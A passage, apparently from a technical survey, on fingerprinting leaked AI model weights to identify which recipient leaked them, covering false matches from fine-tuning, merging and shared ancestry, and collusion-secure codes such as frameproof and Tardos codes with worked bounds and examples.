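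A threshold can also fail because the suspect model runs under different conditions from the reference. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studies companies that resell access to AI models and may secretly substitute cheaper ones. One way to check for substitution is to ask the model for a random number, since each model tends to favor certain numbers. Tian set the threshold using fresh conversations, then asked the same questions in the middle of long ones. The test wrongly flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and the genuine Gemma-3-27B in all of them. When asked for a random digit, Gemma answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones.

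Tian reduced the error by sending the same conversation to the official model and ranking the suspect's reply among the official replies. On two commercial models, this method flagged honest services 5.6% of the time. A tracer looking for a leaked copy could similarly test unmarked and innocent copies, using whatever it can discover of the suspect service's system prompt, conversation history and sampling settings.

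### Fine-tuned and merged copies

Fine-tuning a leaked model mostly causes tracers to miss the leaker. But if the model no longer gives its fingerprint answers after fine-tuning, a tracer who always names the recipient with the highest score may also accuse someone innocent.

The damage varies greatly between fingerprints and models. Xu, Han and Xing fine-tuned four marked models on Alpaca. One older method, Instructional Fingerprinting, kept all its trained answers in Mistral and half in Falcon, but none in Llama 2 or Llama 3. Another, Chain & Hash, lost every answer in all four. Their own method still recognised between 15% and 96% of its memorised texts, depending on the model and the texts. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) had better results on a 9-billion-parameter model, where 88% of the fingerprint survived fine-tuning on Alpaca and 94% survived fine-tuning on maths problems.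 Gloaguen and colleagues detected their French watermark in every test after fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation.

Model merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. Xu, Han and Xing merged a marked copy of Mistral with an unmarked chat version, and found that the Chain & Hash fingerprint was badly weakened even when the marked copy made up 70% of the result. Their own fingerprint remained detectable at 10%. *FPEdit* likewise reports that a method based on rarely used tokens kept its whole fingerprint at every proportion tested. Such durable fingerprints help trace the source copy, but they also appear in models that are mostly someone else's work. A hobbyist who unknowingly merged a leaked copy of firm 17's model into another model and released the result would also release firm 17's fingerprint.

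These experiments measure how much of one owner's fingerprint survives. To find out how often fine-tuning or merging causes a copy to be attributed to the wrong recipient, researchers have to give many copies of the same base model different fingerprints, alter the copies, and compare each one with every fingerprint in the registry.

### Models with the same ancestor

In their survey, Xu and colleagues call a fingerprint reliable if unrelated models do not reproduce it. That criterion does not cover false matches among the 200 firms' copies, which are all closely related. Many tests identify a model's ancestor, some of them very accurately, but they would not show which firm's copy leaked, because all the copies share the same ancestor. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares how models internally represent a refusal to answer, and assigned all 76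 modified models in its test to the correct one of six base families. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) identified the correct family for 94% of 58 models from five families.

Even a perfect ancestry test cannot distinguish firm 17's copy from firm 52's, and neither can a mark shared by every copy. The clearest example is *SeedPrints* (2025), which traces a model to the random numbers that filled its weights before training. Those numbers leave a lasting bias in the tokens the model selects, but every recipient's copy started from the same ones.

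Making an ancestry test more robust does not help it tell one recipient's copy from another's. Designers look for features that survive fine-tuning, quantisation and other changes, and those features also survive the small alteration that distinguishes firm 17's copy from firm 52's. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) aims to show that a suspect behaves like a member of the source model's family, not that the two models are identical. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) similarly describes secret prompts and answers as something only the source's lineage can reproduce.

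Benchmarks for these tests can count a wrong accusation as a success. *Stemma* labels two models as a correct match whenever they belong to the same family, so attributing firm 52's copy to firm 17 would count as correct.

Fingerprinting can implicate a company that never received the developer's model if both built on the same public model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) studies systems that combine a language model with a component for processing images. Many of these systems use the same publicly available language model. Existing tests may identify two of them as the same model because their language components are similar, even if their image components and training data differ. A developer who built on a public model would therefore need to compare the suspect with other products built on that model before claiming a leak.

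Related models sometimes differ enough to tell apart. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained classifiers to decide which of two models from the same family wrote a given answer. Some pairs were easy to separate, but on others the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. If firm 17 had fine-tuned its copy on its own data before the leak, similar differences might link the leaked weights to that fine-tuned version. Unmodified copies would differ only in the fingerprints the developer had added.

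## Codes that stop colluders from copying an innocent recipient's mark

Recipients who pool their copies can produce another recipient's fingerprint, either on purpose or by accident while trying to hide their own. If the result matches the innocent recipient's fingerprint perfectly, no match threshold will prevent a false accusation. The developer can reduce this risk by choosing fingerprints that small groups can't combine into anyone else's.

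### What colluders can change

Hundreds of years ago, makers of logarithm tables altered the last digit of a few randomly chosen entries, differently in each copy, so they could trace a pirated one. An owner with only one copy could not tell which digits were wrong, but two owners who compared their tables would have found some of them immediately.

*Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (Boneh and Shaw, 1995; journal version 1998) studied this problem for software, documents, music and video. Its analysis relies on the marking assumption, which is that colluders can change a fingerprint only where their copies differ, because where the copies agree they can't tell the fingerprint from the rest of the product. Experiments are needed to determine whether neural network weights satisfy this assumption.

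Suppose firm 17 holds the fingerprint 101001 and firm 52 holds 100011. The fingerprints differ only in the third and fifth positions, so the two firms can produce four words: 100001, 100011, 101001 and 101011. If a third firm holds 101011, firms 17 and 52 can release a copy with its fingerprint. They can do this without knowing that the third firm exists, because choosing the two bits at random gives them a one in four chance of framing it.

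For a coalition P, the set of words it can produce is

F(P) = {x : in every position, x has the same symbol as some member of P}

If the members' binary fingerprints differ in d places, F(P) contains 2ᵈ words. Two random 128-bit fingerprints differ in about 64 places, so two colluders holding them can choose from about 18 quintillion words.

This definition assumes that colluders can use only symbols that appear in their own copies. Panoui's *Wide-Sense Fingerprinting Codes and Honeycomb Arrays* also considers stronger colluders, who can write any symbol at a position where their copies differ, or make that position unreadable. With binary fingerprints, the only added power is making positions unreadable, because colluders whose copies differ at a position already have both a 0 and a 1 there.

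### Frameproof codes

In this field, a code is the whole set of fingerprints that a developer might issue. A code C is c-frameproof if no coalition of up to c recipients can produce the fingerprint of anyone outside it:

F(P) ∩ C = P for every coalition P in C with at most c members

*Bounds and Algorithms for Frameproof Codes and Related Combinatorial Structures* (Dalai, Della Fiore and colleagues, 2023) uses an equivalent test. For every recipient and every group of c others, there must be a position where the recipient's symbol differs from the symbols of everyone in the group. The group can't produce the recipient's symbol in that position, so it can't copy the whole fingerprint.

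The simplest frameproof code gives recipient i a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. With four recipients, the fingerprints are 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. A coalition of any size that leaves out recipient i has only 0s in position i. Its members see no difference there, so they can't write a 1 and can't produce recipient i's fingerprint.

This code needs one position for each recipient, so 10,000 recipients would need 10,000 bits instead of the 128 in the earlier example. Two colluders can also escape identification by comparing their copies, finding the two positions that hold their 1s, and changing both to 0. Any group of two or more recipients could have produced the resulting all-zero word, so it is not evidence against any particular recipient.

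The code's guarantee holds only if the tracer reads the mark correctly. If the tracer misreads a single 0 in the all-zero word as a 1, the result matches one recipient's fingerprint exactly. With 10,000 recipients and two colluders, 9,998 of the 10,000 possible misreadings would point to an innocent recipient.

### Shorter frameproof codes

Random fingerprints need far fewer bits to protect against pairs of colluders. In any one position, the chance that both colluders lack the bit a particular third recipient holds is one in four. They can copy that recipient's fingerprint only if this happens in none of the 128 positions, which has a probability of (3/4)¹²⁸, or about 1 in 10 quadrillion. There are about 500 billion ways to choose a pair and a victim from 10,000 recipients, so the chance that any pair could frame anyone is at most about 1 in 20,000.

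The same fingerprints fail against coalitions of three. The chance that three given recipients can produce a given fourth recipient's fingerprint is (7/8)¹²⁸, or about 1 in 26 million, but there are so many ways to choose the four recipients that about 63 million of those choices would allow framing.

*Frameproof Codes* (Blackburn, 2003) describes a polynomial construction that can guarantee protection against larger coalitions. In a simple version for pairs of colluders, the developer assigns each recipient a different straight line, y = a + bx, and uses its values at x = 1, 2 and 3 as the fingerprint. Every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101, so each value is one of 101 numbers and there are 101² = 10,201 lines.

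Two colluders cannot produce a third recipient's fingerprint. The fingerprint has three values, so at least two would have to come from the same colluder. That colluder's line would then share two points with the third recipient's line. Two points determine a line, so the lines would be the same, but every recipient has a different one.

For larger coalitions, the developer uses longer fingerprints and may use polynomials of higher degree. Among c colluders filling n positions, at least one has to supply n/c of them, rounded up. If that many values determine the polynomial, the colluders can't copy anyone else's fingerprint. With q possible values in each position, where q is a prime power and at least n, the number of fingerprints is

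N = q^⌈n/c⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. To store such a fingerprint in bits, the developer can replace each value with a string of q bits containing a single 1. Boneh and Shaw combined codes in this way. Colluders can spoil one of these strings, but they can't turn it into a value that none of them holds. The table gives the resulting lengths for codes that support at least 10,000 recipients.

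| Largest coalition | Values in a fingerprint | Choices for each value | Fingerprints available | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 11 | 14,641 | 77 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 14,641 | 110 |
| 5 | 11 | 23 | 12,167 | 253 |
| 10 | 21 | 23 | 12,167 | 483 |

For pairs, 77 bits are enough where the code with a single 1 needs 10,000.

### How many recipients a frameproof code can hold

Staddon, Stinson and Wei (2000), in *Combinatorial properties of frameproof and traceability codes*, looked for limits on the size of these codes. For n positions with q possible symbols, they showed that a c-frameproof code can hold at most

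N ≤ c(q^⌈n/c⌉ − 1)

Blackburn proves a slightly tighter version by dividing the positions into c groups of nearly equal size. If each group has some other recipient with the same symbols as firm 17, then those recipients, at most c of them, can together assemble firm 17's fingerprint one group at a time. In a frameproof code, every recipient must therefore have at least one group in which its symbols are unique. A group of k positions has only qᵏ possible patterns, so at most qᵏ recipients can be unique there. The code can have no more recipients than the sum of these limits over the c groups.

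The fingerprints designed by Liu and his co-authors have 16 positions with four possible values each, giving 4.3 billion combinations. Under the marking assumption, a developer could issue at most 131,070 of them while preventing any two recipients from copying another recipient's fingerprint. The limit falls to 6,141 for coalitions of three and 1,020 for coalitions of four. The largest code that exists may be smaller. *Quantitative frameproof codes and hypergraphs* (2025) reports that later constructions closely match Blackburn's limits when the number of symbols is large. However, *On tight bounds for binary frameproof codes* (Guo, Stinson and van Trung, 2014) notes that much less is known when there are fewer symbols than colluders.

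Dalai and colleagues show that binary frameproof codes for N recipients and coalitions of up to c members can have a length of the order of c² log N, and that the length must be at least of the order of (c²/log c) log(N/c). Doubling the number of recipients therefore adds relatively little to the length, while doubling the coalition size makes the code roughly four times as long. They also give a randomised algorithm that builds such codes in time proportional to the length times N². An earlier algorithm for closely related codes achieved similar lengths, but its running time grew so quickly with coalition size that it was impractical even for small coalitions.

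For large coalitions, no code is shorter than the one with a single 1 in each fingerprint. Guo and colleagues proved this for binary codes with up to 3c positions, where c is the coalition size and is at least 3. *Improved upper bounds for wide-sense frameproof codes* (Zhao and Zhang, 2024) extended the result to lengths below about 0.86(c − 1)². In that range, a code with n positions can protect at most n recipients, so a developer needs at least 200 bits to protect 200 firms against every coalition of 17. Apart from swapping 0s and 1s, the single-1 code is the only binary code that does this in exactly 200 bits.

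### Colluders who only need a near match

A frameproof code stops colluders from exactly copying an innocent recipient's fingerprint, but the tracer in the earlier example, which used random 128-bit fingerprints, accepts a match with up to 32 wrong bits.

Suppose firms 17 and 52 have learned another firm's fingerprint. Wherever their own copies differ, they choose the bit that the other firm holds. The result is wrong only where both colluders have the opposite bit, which happens in a quarter of the positions, or 32 bits, on average. The tracer tolerates exactly 32 wrong bits, so the pair would frame the firm about 55% of the time, even though the code is almost certainly 2-frameproof.

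To rule this out, the developer would need a code in which more than 32 positions separate each recipient from every pair of others. Secrecy also helps, because colluders who know nothing about the other firm's fingerprint have a 1 in 156 million chance of producing a near match, the same as for an accidental match.

### When the tracer can name a colluder

A frameproof code doesn't let the tracer identify who made a word that is assigned to no recipient, such as the all-zero word. *New Bounds For Frameproof Codes* (2014) notes that researchers widely considered these codes to have no traceability for ordinary digital fingerprinting. Other codes do more to identify colluders, and a small example from Panoui shows how their guarantees differ. It has four recipients, and each fingerprint has three positions that can hold 0, 1 or 2.

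| Recipient | Fingerprint |
|---|---|
| A | 000 |
| B | 011 |
| C | 102 |
| D | 220 |

If at most two recipients collude, and in each position they can use only a symbol that one of them has there, the code is frameproof because no pair can produce another recipient's fingerprint. B and C, for example, can't produce A's because neither has a 0 in the last position.

It is also a secure frameproof code, meaning two coalitions with no member in common cannot produce the same word. Any word made by A and B starts with 0, while any word made by C and D starts with 1 or 2. The second position separates A and C from B and D in the same way, and the third separates A and D from B and C. The code with a single 1 in each fingerprint is not secure frameproof, because the first two of four recipients can produce 0000 and so can the last two.

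When two colluders make a word that isn't anyone's fingerprint, a secure frameproof code lets the tracer either identify one colluder or narrow the search to three recipients, two of whom are guilty. Stinson, van Trung and Wei proved this by considering all the pairs that could have made the word. Any two of these pairs must share a recipient. Either all the pairs share the same recipient, who must be guilty, or they are the three pairs that three recipients can form. In the second case, accusing any one of the three risks accusing the innocent one.

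Codes with the identifiable parent property remove this uncertainty. In such a code, all the coalitions that could have made a given word have at least one member in common. Ahlswede and Cai's *Codes with the Identifiable Parent Property and the Multiple-Access Channel* credits these codes to Hollmann, van Lint, Linnartz and Tolhuizen. The four-recipient code has this property. If the tracer finds 001, B must have taken part, because only B has a 1 in the last position. B's partner could have been A or C, so the tracer can accuse only B.

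A traceability code also guarantees that the tracer can find a colluder by looking for the closest match. At least one colluder's fingerprint must differ from the recovered word in fewer positions than any innocent recipient's does. The four-recipient code doesn't meet this condition. If B and C produce 001, that word differs in one position from B's fingerprint and in one position from A's. A tracer looking for the closest match would find a tie between B, who is guilty, and A, who is innocent, even though the last position proves that B took part.

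Panoui shows that every traceability code has the identifiable parent property, every code with that property is secure frameproof, and every secure frameproof code is frameproof. The reverse is not true in any of these cases.

A traceability code lets the tracer simply look for the closest match, but it allows fewer fingerprints. The polynomial construction gives a frameproof code with q^⌈n/c⌉ fingerprints, but a traceability code with only q^⌈n/c²⌉. With n = 16 positions, q = 17 possible values and coalitions of c = 2, the frameproof code has about 7 billion fingerprints and the traceability code has 83,521. If a code has only the identifiable parent property, the tracer may have to examine every coalition that could have made the word, and 10,000 recipients form about 50 million pairs.

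### Why no binary code can always name a colluder

Boneh and Shaw proved that no binary code with three or more recipients can always identify a colluder without any risk of accusing someone innocent, even if at most two recipients collude. The proof uses the majority word of any three fingerprints, which has in each position the bit that at least two of them share.

| | Fingerprint |
|---|---|
| Firm 17 | 101001 |
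| Firm 52 | 100011 |
| Firm 80 | 111010 |
| Majority word | 101011 |

Any two of firms 17, 52 and 80 can produce the majority word. Where the two firms' bits agree, they form a majority of the three, so the majority word contains their shared bit. Where their bits differ, the marking assumption lets them write either one, including the majority bit.

Suppose the tracer finds a leaked model with the mark 101011. Accusing firm 17 would be wrong if firms 52 and 80 made the copy, and accusing firm 52 or firm 80 carries the same risk, because no firm belongs to all three pairs. If the tracer accuses nobody, the colluders escape. Better analysis of the mark can't help, because the mark is identical whichever pair made it. Longer fingerprints don't help either, because the argument works for any length. Adding recipients doesn't remove the problem, since any larger code still contains three fingerprints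 with a majority word.

The four-recipient code avoids this problem because three recipients can have three different symbols in the same position, which leaves no majority. For example, A, B and C have 0, 1 and 2 in the last position. But the code works only if the colluders can't erase symbols. If they can, any two of A, B and C can produce a word with 0 in the first two positions and nothing readable in the last. Panoui proves that if colluders can either erase a symbol where they differ or replace it with one that none of them holds, no code with three or more recipients has the identifiable parent property.

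Even if colluders can't do either, Staddon and colleagues showed that a code needs more symbols than there are colluders to guarantee that the tracer can identify one of them. With at most c symbols, at least two of any c + 1 recipients must have the same symbol in each position. A word made from these repeated symbols could come from any c of those recipients, because leaving one out still leaves someone who holds each symbol. No recipient belongs to all of these coalitions. Liu and colleagues use four possible values, so a developer can't guarantee that the tracer will identify a member of every coalition of four.

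A developer that insists on never accusing an innocent recipient can use a frameproof code and accuse only on an exact match. This rule never implicates an innocent recipient if the tracer reads the mark correctly and the coalition is no larger than the code allows, but colluders can often avoid being identified. To identify a colluder reliably, the developer has to accept some chance of a false accusation.

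That chance can be very small because the colluders don't know everyone's fingerprints. To produce the majority word, firms 17 and 52 have to choose firm 80's bit everywhere their copies differ. Random 128-bit fingerprints differ in about 64 places, so if firm 80's fingerprint is secret, the chance of guessing every bit correctly is about 1 in 18 quintillion. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme Based on Tardos Codes* (Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) recounts that Boneh and Shaw responded to their own impossibility result by introducing codes that keep the probability of framing an innocent recipient below a chosen limit, ε.

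## Codes that bound the chance of accusing anyone innocent

Boneh and Shaw's codes kept the chance of a false accusation below ε, but they were too long to be practical. Charpentier and colleagues put the length of these codes on the order of c⁴ log(N/ε) log(1/ε), so doubling the coalition size c makes the fingerprint about 16 times as long. In 2003 Gábor Tardos presented a code whose length grows with c² instead (the journal version appeared in 2008). He also proved that no code's length can grow more slowly than c².

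### How a Tardos code works

The developer first draws a secret bias for each position in the fingerprint. The bias pᵢ is the probability that a recipient's bit at position i will be a 1. If pᵢ is 0.1, about one recipient in ten gets a 1 there and the others get a 0. The biases come from the arcsine distribution, which has the density

f(p) = 1 / (π√(p(1 − p)))

To draw each bias, the developer can pick a random angle between 0 and 90 degrees and square its sine. About 40% of the resulting biases are below 0.1 or above 0.9. Tardos excluded the most extreme values by keeping every bias between t and 1 − t, where t is 1/(300c) for c colluders, or 1/900 for three.

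Next, the developer draws each recipient's bits independently using these biases, and keeps both the biases and the fingerprints secret. When a copy leaks, the tracer reads its mark, which may be a mixture of several fingerprints and is called the leaked word here. The tracer then goes through the positions and gives each recipient points for agreeing or disagreeing with it. Tardos ignored the positions where the leaked word has a 0. Boris Škorić and colleagues later introduced a symmetric score that uses every position:

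| Recipient's bit | Leaked bit is 1 | Leaked bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +√((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) | −√((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) |
| 0 | −√(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) | +√(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) |

With a bias of 0.1, a recipient gains 3 points for sharing a 1 with the leaked word but only a third of a point for sharing a 0, because most recipients have a 0 there. The tracer adds up the points and accuses every recipient whose total exceeds a threshold Z.

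Simply counting matching bits would work badly with this code. The leaked word follows the same biases as every fingerprint, so innocent recipients match it on far more than half the bits. Charpentier and colleagues put the figure at three quarters for an interleaving attack, in which the colluders take each bit from a randomly chosen member of their group. With three colluders, each would match only about 83% of the bits.

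### Why innocent scores stay near zero

Suppose the bias at some position is 0.1 and the leaked bit is a 1. An innocent recipient has a 10% chance of gaining 3 points and a 90% chance of losing a third of a point:

mean = 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0

variance = 0.1 × 3² + 0.9 × (1/3)² = 1

If the leaked bit is a 0, gains become losses and vice versa, so the mean and variance stay the same. For any other bias p, the mean is √(p(1 − p)) − √(p(1 − p)), which is 0, and the variance is (1 − p) + p, which is 1. Simone and Škorić (2011) note in *Accusation probabilities in Tardos codes* that no other choice of points has both properties.

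The variances of independent quantities add, so over m positions an innocent recipient's score has a mean of 0 and a variance of m. For a 542-bit fingerprint, the standard deviation is about 23 points.

This calculation takes the leaked word as given. It holds for any number of colluders, however they chose the word's bits, and even if the tracer misread some of them, as long as the innocent recipient's bits are independent of the result. They may not be independent if the colluders have seen the registry, or if a dishonest developer alters the secret biases after reading the leaked word.

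To set a threshold, the developer also needs to know how often an innocent score strays far above zero. Laarhoven and de Weger adapt Tardos's proof, which applies Markov's inequality to an exponential of the score S:

P(S > Z) ≤ e^(−αZ) × E[e^(αS)] ≤ e^(−αZ + rα²m)

E means the average, α is a positive number chosen to make the limit small, and r is a constant above 1/2. If a single position can add many points, the proof needs a larger r or a smaller α, either of which weakens the limit, so Tardos excluded extreme biases. Even with his cutoff for three colluders, sharing a 1 at a position with a bias of 1/900 adds 30 points.

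For very long codes, r can be close to 1/2, and the best α gives a limit of e^(−Z²/(2m)). Setting this equal to ε/N, the allowance for each recipient, gives

Z = √(2m ln(N/ε))

With 200 recipients, 542 bits and ε = 0.001, the threshold is 115 points, or about five standard deviations above the innocent average.

### Coalitions larger than planned

Colluders tend to score above zero because the leaked word is made from their own bits. Where they all have the same bit, the marking assumption forces them to keep it, and they all gain points. Where their bits differ, they can choose which to use, but they can't lower their expected total without knowing the biases.

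Laarhoven and de Weger's proof contains the reason. Suppose x of the c colluders have a 1 at some position and the coalition writes a 1 there. Ignoring the cutoff, that pattern contributes the following amount to the coalition's expected total:

(1/π) ∫₀¹ pˣ(1 − p)^(c−x) [x/p − (c − x)/(1 − p)] dp = (1/π) [pˣ(1 − p)^(c−x)]₀¹

The expression in the last brackets is 0 at both ends whenever x is between 1 and c − 1, so the contribution is 0. Writing a 0 instead only reverses the sign, so that contribution is also 0. The integral has this property because of the arcsine distribution. Only the positions where all the colluders agree contribute on average, and they give the coalition 2/π points for each position in the code. If the members share the risk equally, each has an expected score of 2m/(πc).

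The table applies this to the 542-bit code with a threshold of 115. The last column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution.

| Colluders | Average score of each | Chance of accusing a given colluder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 345 | almost certain |
| 2 | 173 | over 99% |
| 3 | 115 | about 50% |
| 5 | 69 | about 2% |
| 10 | 35 | well under 1% |

A coalition larger than planned divides the same total score among more members, so their scores fall below the threshold and the tracer accuses nobody. Innocent recipients' scores still average 0 with a standard deviation of 23. The bound on false accusations stays the same because the planned coalition size affects it only through the cutoff and the threshold, which the developer chose beforehand. A frameproof code gives innocent recipients no guarantee when the coalition is larger than planned.

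Even when a coalition is small, the code might not identify all its members. *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (2011) points out that the colluders can sacrifice one member by releasing that member's copy unchanged. Nothing in the leaked copy would then distinguish the others from innocent recipients, so the code can only be guaranteed to identify at least one colluder.

### How long the code has to be

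Tardos's original construction needs

m = 100c² ⌈ln(N/ε)⌉

For large coalitions, Laarhoven and de Weger proved that a length of about (π²/2)c² ln(N/ε) is enough with the symmetric score. They also proved a result with a constant of 23.79 that holds for all coalitions of two or more. The table compares the three formulas for coalitions of three and ε = 0.001.

| Formula | 200 recipients | 20,000 recipients |
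|---|---|---|
| Tardos's original: 100c² ⌈ln(N/ε)⌉ | 11,700 bits | 15,300 bits |
| Proved for any c ≥ 2: 23.79c² ln(N/ε) | 2,614 bits | 3,600 bits |
| Asymptotic estimate: (π²/2)c² ln(N/ε) | 542 bits | 747 bits |

By the asymptotic estimate, a hundred times as many recipients require a code only 38% longer. The estimate for pairs of colluders among 200 recipients is 241 bits, so the 128-bit fingerprints in the earlier examples would be too short even for that case.

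Simone and Škorić blame two of Tardos's design choices for his large constant. Tardos ignored the positions where the leaked copy has a 0, which wasted half the information, and correcting this made the code four times shorter. He also tied the chance of missing the whole coalition to the chance of accusing an innocent recipient, so reducing one meant reducing the other. Simone and Škorić argue that catching colluders half the time is already a deterrent, whereas false accusations have to be very rare. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, separated the two risks and replaced the constants that Tardos had chosen arbitrarily.

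The 23.79 formula sets strict limits on both kinds of error. With 200 recipients and ε = 0.001, it guarantees that the tracer misses the whole coalition at most once in 200,000 cases. Laarhoven and de Weger show that accepting more misses allows a much shorter code. For two colluders among a million recipients, allowing the tracer to miss half of all coalitions reduces the constant to 10.89 and the code length from about 1,970 bits to about 900.

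At 542 bits, the asymptotic estimate puts the average score of three colluders exactly at the threshold, so a code of that length could also miss them often. The estimate is also not proven at that length, because with the cutoff at 1/900, a single position can contribute too many points for the proof to use an r close to 1/2.

Reading errors require an even longer code. If the tracer misreads each bit with probability q, the asymptotic estimate of the length has to be divided by (1 − 2q)². With the 20% error rate used earlier, 542 bits become 1,506. The errors weaken the colluders' scores but don't change the mean or variance of innocent recipients' scores. Karim and colleagues calculated a guarantee for a finite code with 10 recipients and 2,048 bits, 15% of them misread at random. A threshold of about 215 keeps the chance of any false accusation below 0.1% and the chance of missing a coalition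 of up to three at about 0.2%. The asymptotic formula would have given a length of 835 bits.

Random misreading is easier to handle than deliberate damage. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) notes that Tardos's code is not robust if colluders can erase some of the bits, including ones on which all their copies agree. A variant by Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery is robust to such erasures.

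### Worst-case attacks

Designers often test codes against colluders who choose each bit by majority vote, writing the bit most of them have, or by minority vote, writing the rarer one. In *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes*, Furon and Pérez-Freire (2009) looked for the strategy that reveals the least information about the colluders' fingerprints. They found that majority and minority votes are far from the worst case, so tests limited to those attacks can greatly overestimate how well a code performs.

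Attacks of this kind mainly help the colluders escape. An innocent recipient's score has a mean of zero and the same variance under every attack, but an attack can change how often the score is extreme enough to cause a false accusation. Simone and Škorić studied variants of the code outside the standard binary design and found that the normal distribution is accurate near the centre but less so in the tails. For some realistic settings, the actual chance of a false accusation was lower than a normal distribution would give.

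Colluders can evade tracing much more effectively if they learn the biases. Suppose one of three colluders has a 1 at a position with a bias of 0.1, and the other two have a 0. Writing a 1 would add 2.33 points to their combined score, while writing a 0 would subtract 2.33. Without the biases they can't tell which choice is safer, but with them they can lower their total at every position where their copies differ. Furon and Pérez-Freire show that tracing is still possible in theory, but it requires a much longer code. An innocent recipient's score would still have a mean of zero, because the colluders can't learn that recipient's bits from the biases.

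### Scoring recipients together

The method described so far is a simple decoder, which scores each recipient separately. A joint decoder scores groups of recipients and can find evidence that does not appear in any individual score.

Suppose a developer gives every position a bias of 1/2, and three colluders use a minority vote. In a quarter of positions, on average, all three have the same bit and match the leaked word. In the rest, only one of them matches. Each colluder therefore matches half the bits on average, as an innocent recipient would, and a simple decoder can't find any of them. But in every position, at least one of the three has the leaked bit. For a given group of three innocent recipients, the chance of this is 7/8 in each position and (7/8)ᵐ across all m positions.

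*Short collusion-secure fingerprint codes against three pirates* (Nuida, 2010) uses this test when no individual score reaches the threshold. A million recipients form about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ groups of three. With a 349-bit code, the chance that any entirely innocent group passes is just under 1 in 1,000. Nuida proves that this length is enough for a total error of 0.001, counting missed coalitions and false accusations. An earlier code by Nuida and others needed 877 bits for the same task.

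The shorter code provides less protection if the developer underestimates the size of the coalition. Nuida's error bound covers at most three colluders, because the method's later steps assume that some group of three could have produced the whole leaked word. If four recipients collude, the bound no longer limits the risk to innocent recipients, whereas a simple Tardos decoder's bound still would. Nuida argues that small coalitions are reasonable to assume when the recipients are not anonymous, as with confidential documents inside a company, because a large group would find it hard to collude in secret.

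For large coalitions, Laarhoven and de Weger report that any binary code needs at least 2 ln 2 × c² ln(N/ε) bits, about 28% of the asymptotic length for the standard Tardos code with a simple decoder. Amiri and Tardos showed how to approach that limit with joint decoding, but their method has to examine so many possible coalitions that Simone and Škorić call it impractical. The number of possible groups of three rises from 1.3 million with 200 recipients to 1.3 trillion with 20,000.

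Meerwald and Furon (2011), in *Towards joint decoding of binary Tardos fingerprinting codes*, avoid most of that work by first scoring recipients individually and discarding those who appear innocent. Their decoder then scores pairs and larger groups from the short list that remains. Whenever it accuses someone, it uses that recipient's fingerprint to help explain the leaked word, which makes the other colluders easier to find. An early mistake could therefore affect later accusations.

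Joint decoding also requires more caution about whom to accuse. A group may score highly because of one guilty member, so accusing everyone in it could implicate an innocent recipient. Meerwald and Furon describe one option, accusing only the member most likely to be guilty. The threshold must also account for every group the tracer might accuse. The conference slides *Tardos fingerprinting code* divide the allowed error by the number of groups instead of the number of recipients. With 20,000 recipients and groups of three, a total allowed error of 0.001 leaves less than 1 in 10¹⁵ for each group.

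Better scores can recover some of the lost accuracy without examining groups. *Asymptotics of Fingerprinting and Group Testing* (Laarhoven, 2014) derives scores for both simple and joint decoders, based on how much more likely the leaked word is if a recipient is guilty. It describes simple decoders as fast but suboptimal and joint decoders as slow but optimal.

### The code actually issued

Laarhoven and de Weger's guarantee is an average over all the biases and fingerprints the developer might have drawn. If many developers each drew a new code and suffered a leak, at most a fraction ε of them would accuse someone innocent. But a developer investigating a leak has one set of biases and one leaked word, and the risk for that combination may be higher than average. *Tardos codes for real* (Furon and Desoubeaux, 2014) calls this the "operational mode", in which the code is already in use and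 someone has found a pirated copy.

Karim and colleagues give a limit for this case:

P(any innocent score exceeds Z, given the leaked word and biases) ≤ N × e^(−αZ) × M₁ × M₂ × … × Mₘ

Here Mᵢ is the average of e^(α × points) at position i for an innocent recipient, calculated from the actual bias and leaked bit. A score above the threshold is only a lead until this separate calculation succeeds.

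In the 542-bit example, α is about 0.21. A position with a bias of 1/2 multiplies the limit by 1.02. A position with a bias of 1/900 multiplies the limit by 1.6 if the leaked word has a 1 there, because any innocent recipient who also has a 1 there gains 30 points. Ten such positions would make the limit about 100 times higher than ten with a bias of 1/2. A guarantee averaged over random codes gives this possibility little weight, since most codes and leaks would not produce it.

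A developer could instead choose a threshold high enough for every possible leaked word and set of biases. Karim and colleagues' formula for this gives 290 points for the same 542 bits and 200 recipients. Three colluders average only 115 points, so the tracer would almost always miss them. Checking the actual leaked word allows a lower threshold when the evidence supports it.

*Tardos fingerprinting code* proposes estimating the risk by simulation. The tracer uses the actual biases to generate new fingerprints that no recipient had, and scores them against the leaked word. None of these fingerprints could have been used to make the leaked word, so the proportion that exceed the threshold estimates the chance of accusing a given innocent recipient. With 20,000 recipients and a limit of 0.001 on the chance of accusing anyone innocent, that proportion has to be below 1 in 20 million, so the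 slides recommend special methods for simulating rare events.

Both the formula and the simulation treat an innocent recipient's fingerprint as a fresh random draw, although the registry already contains it. If two recipients have nearly identical fingerprints, the calculated probability accounts for this only as an unlikely outcome of the original draw. Checking for such pairs can't make a fixed binary code safe against every leaked word, because Boneh and Shaw's impossibility result still applies. Nuida's proof therefore requires the coalition to form without knowing the code. An insider with access to the registry could pick recipients whose fingerprints combine into a close match for someone else's.

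## Collusion and mark copying tested on neural networks

The proofs about frameproof and Tardos codes concern strings of bits, but a neural network does not store its fingerprint as a string. The tracer calculates each bit from many weights or infers it from one of the model's answers. Colluders can also do things to weights that they can't do to bits, such as averaging them.

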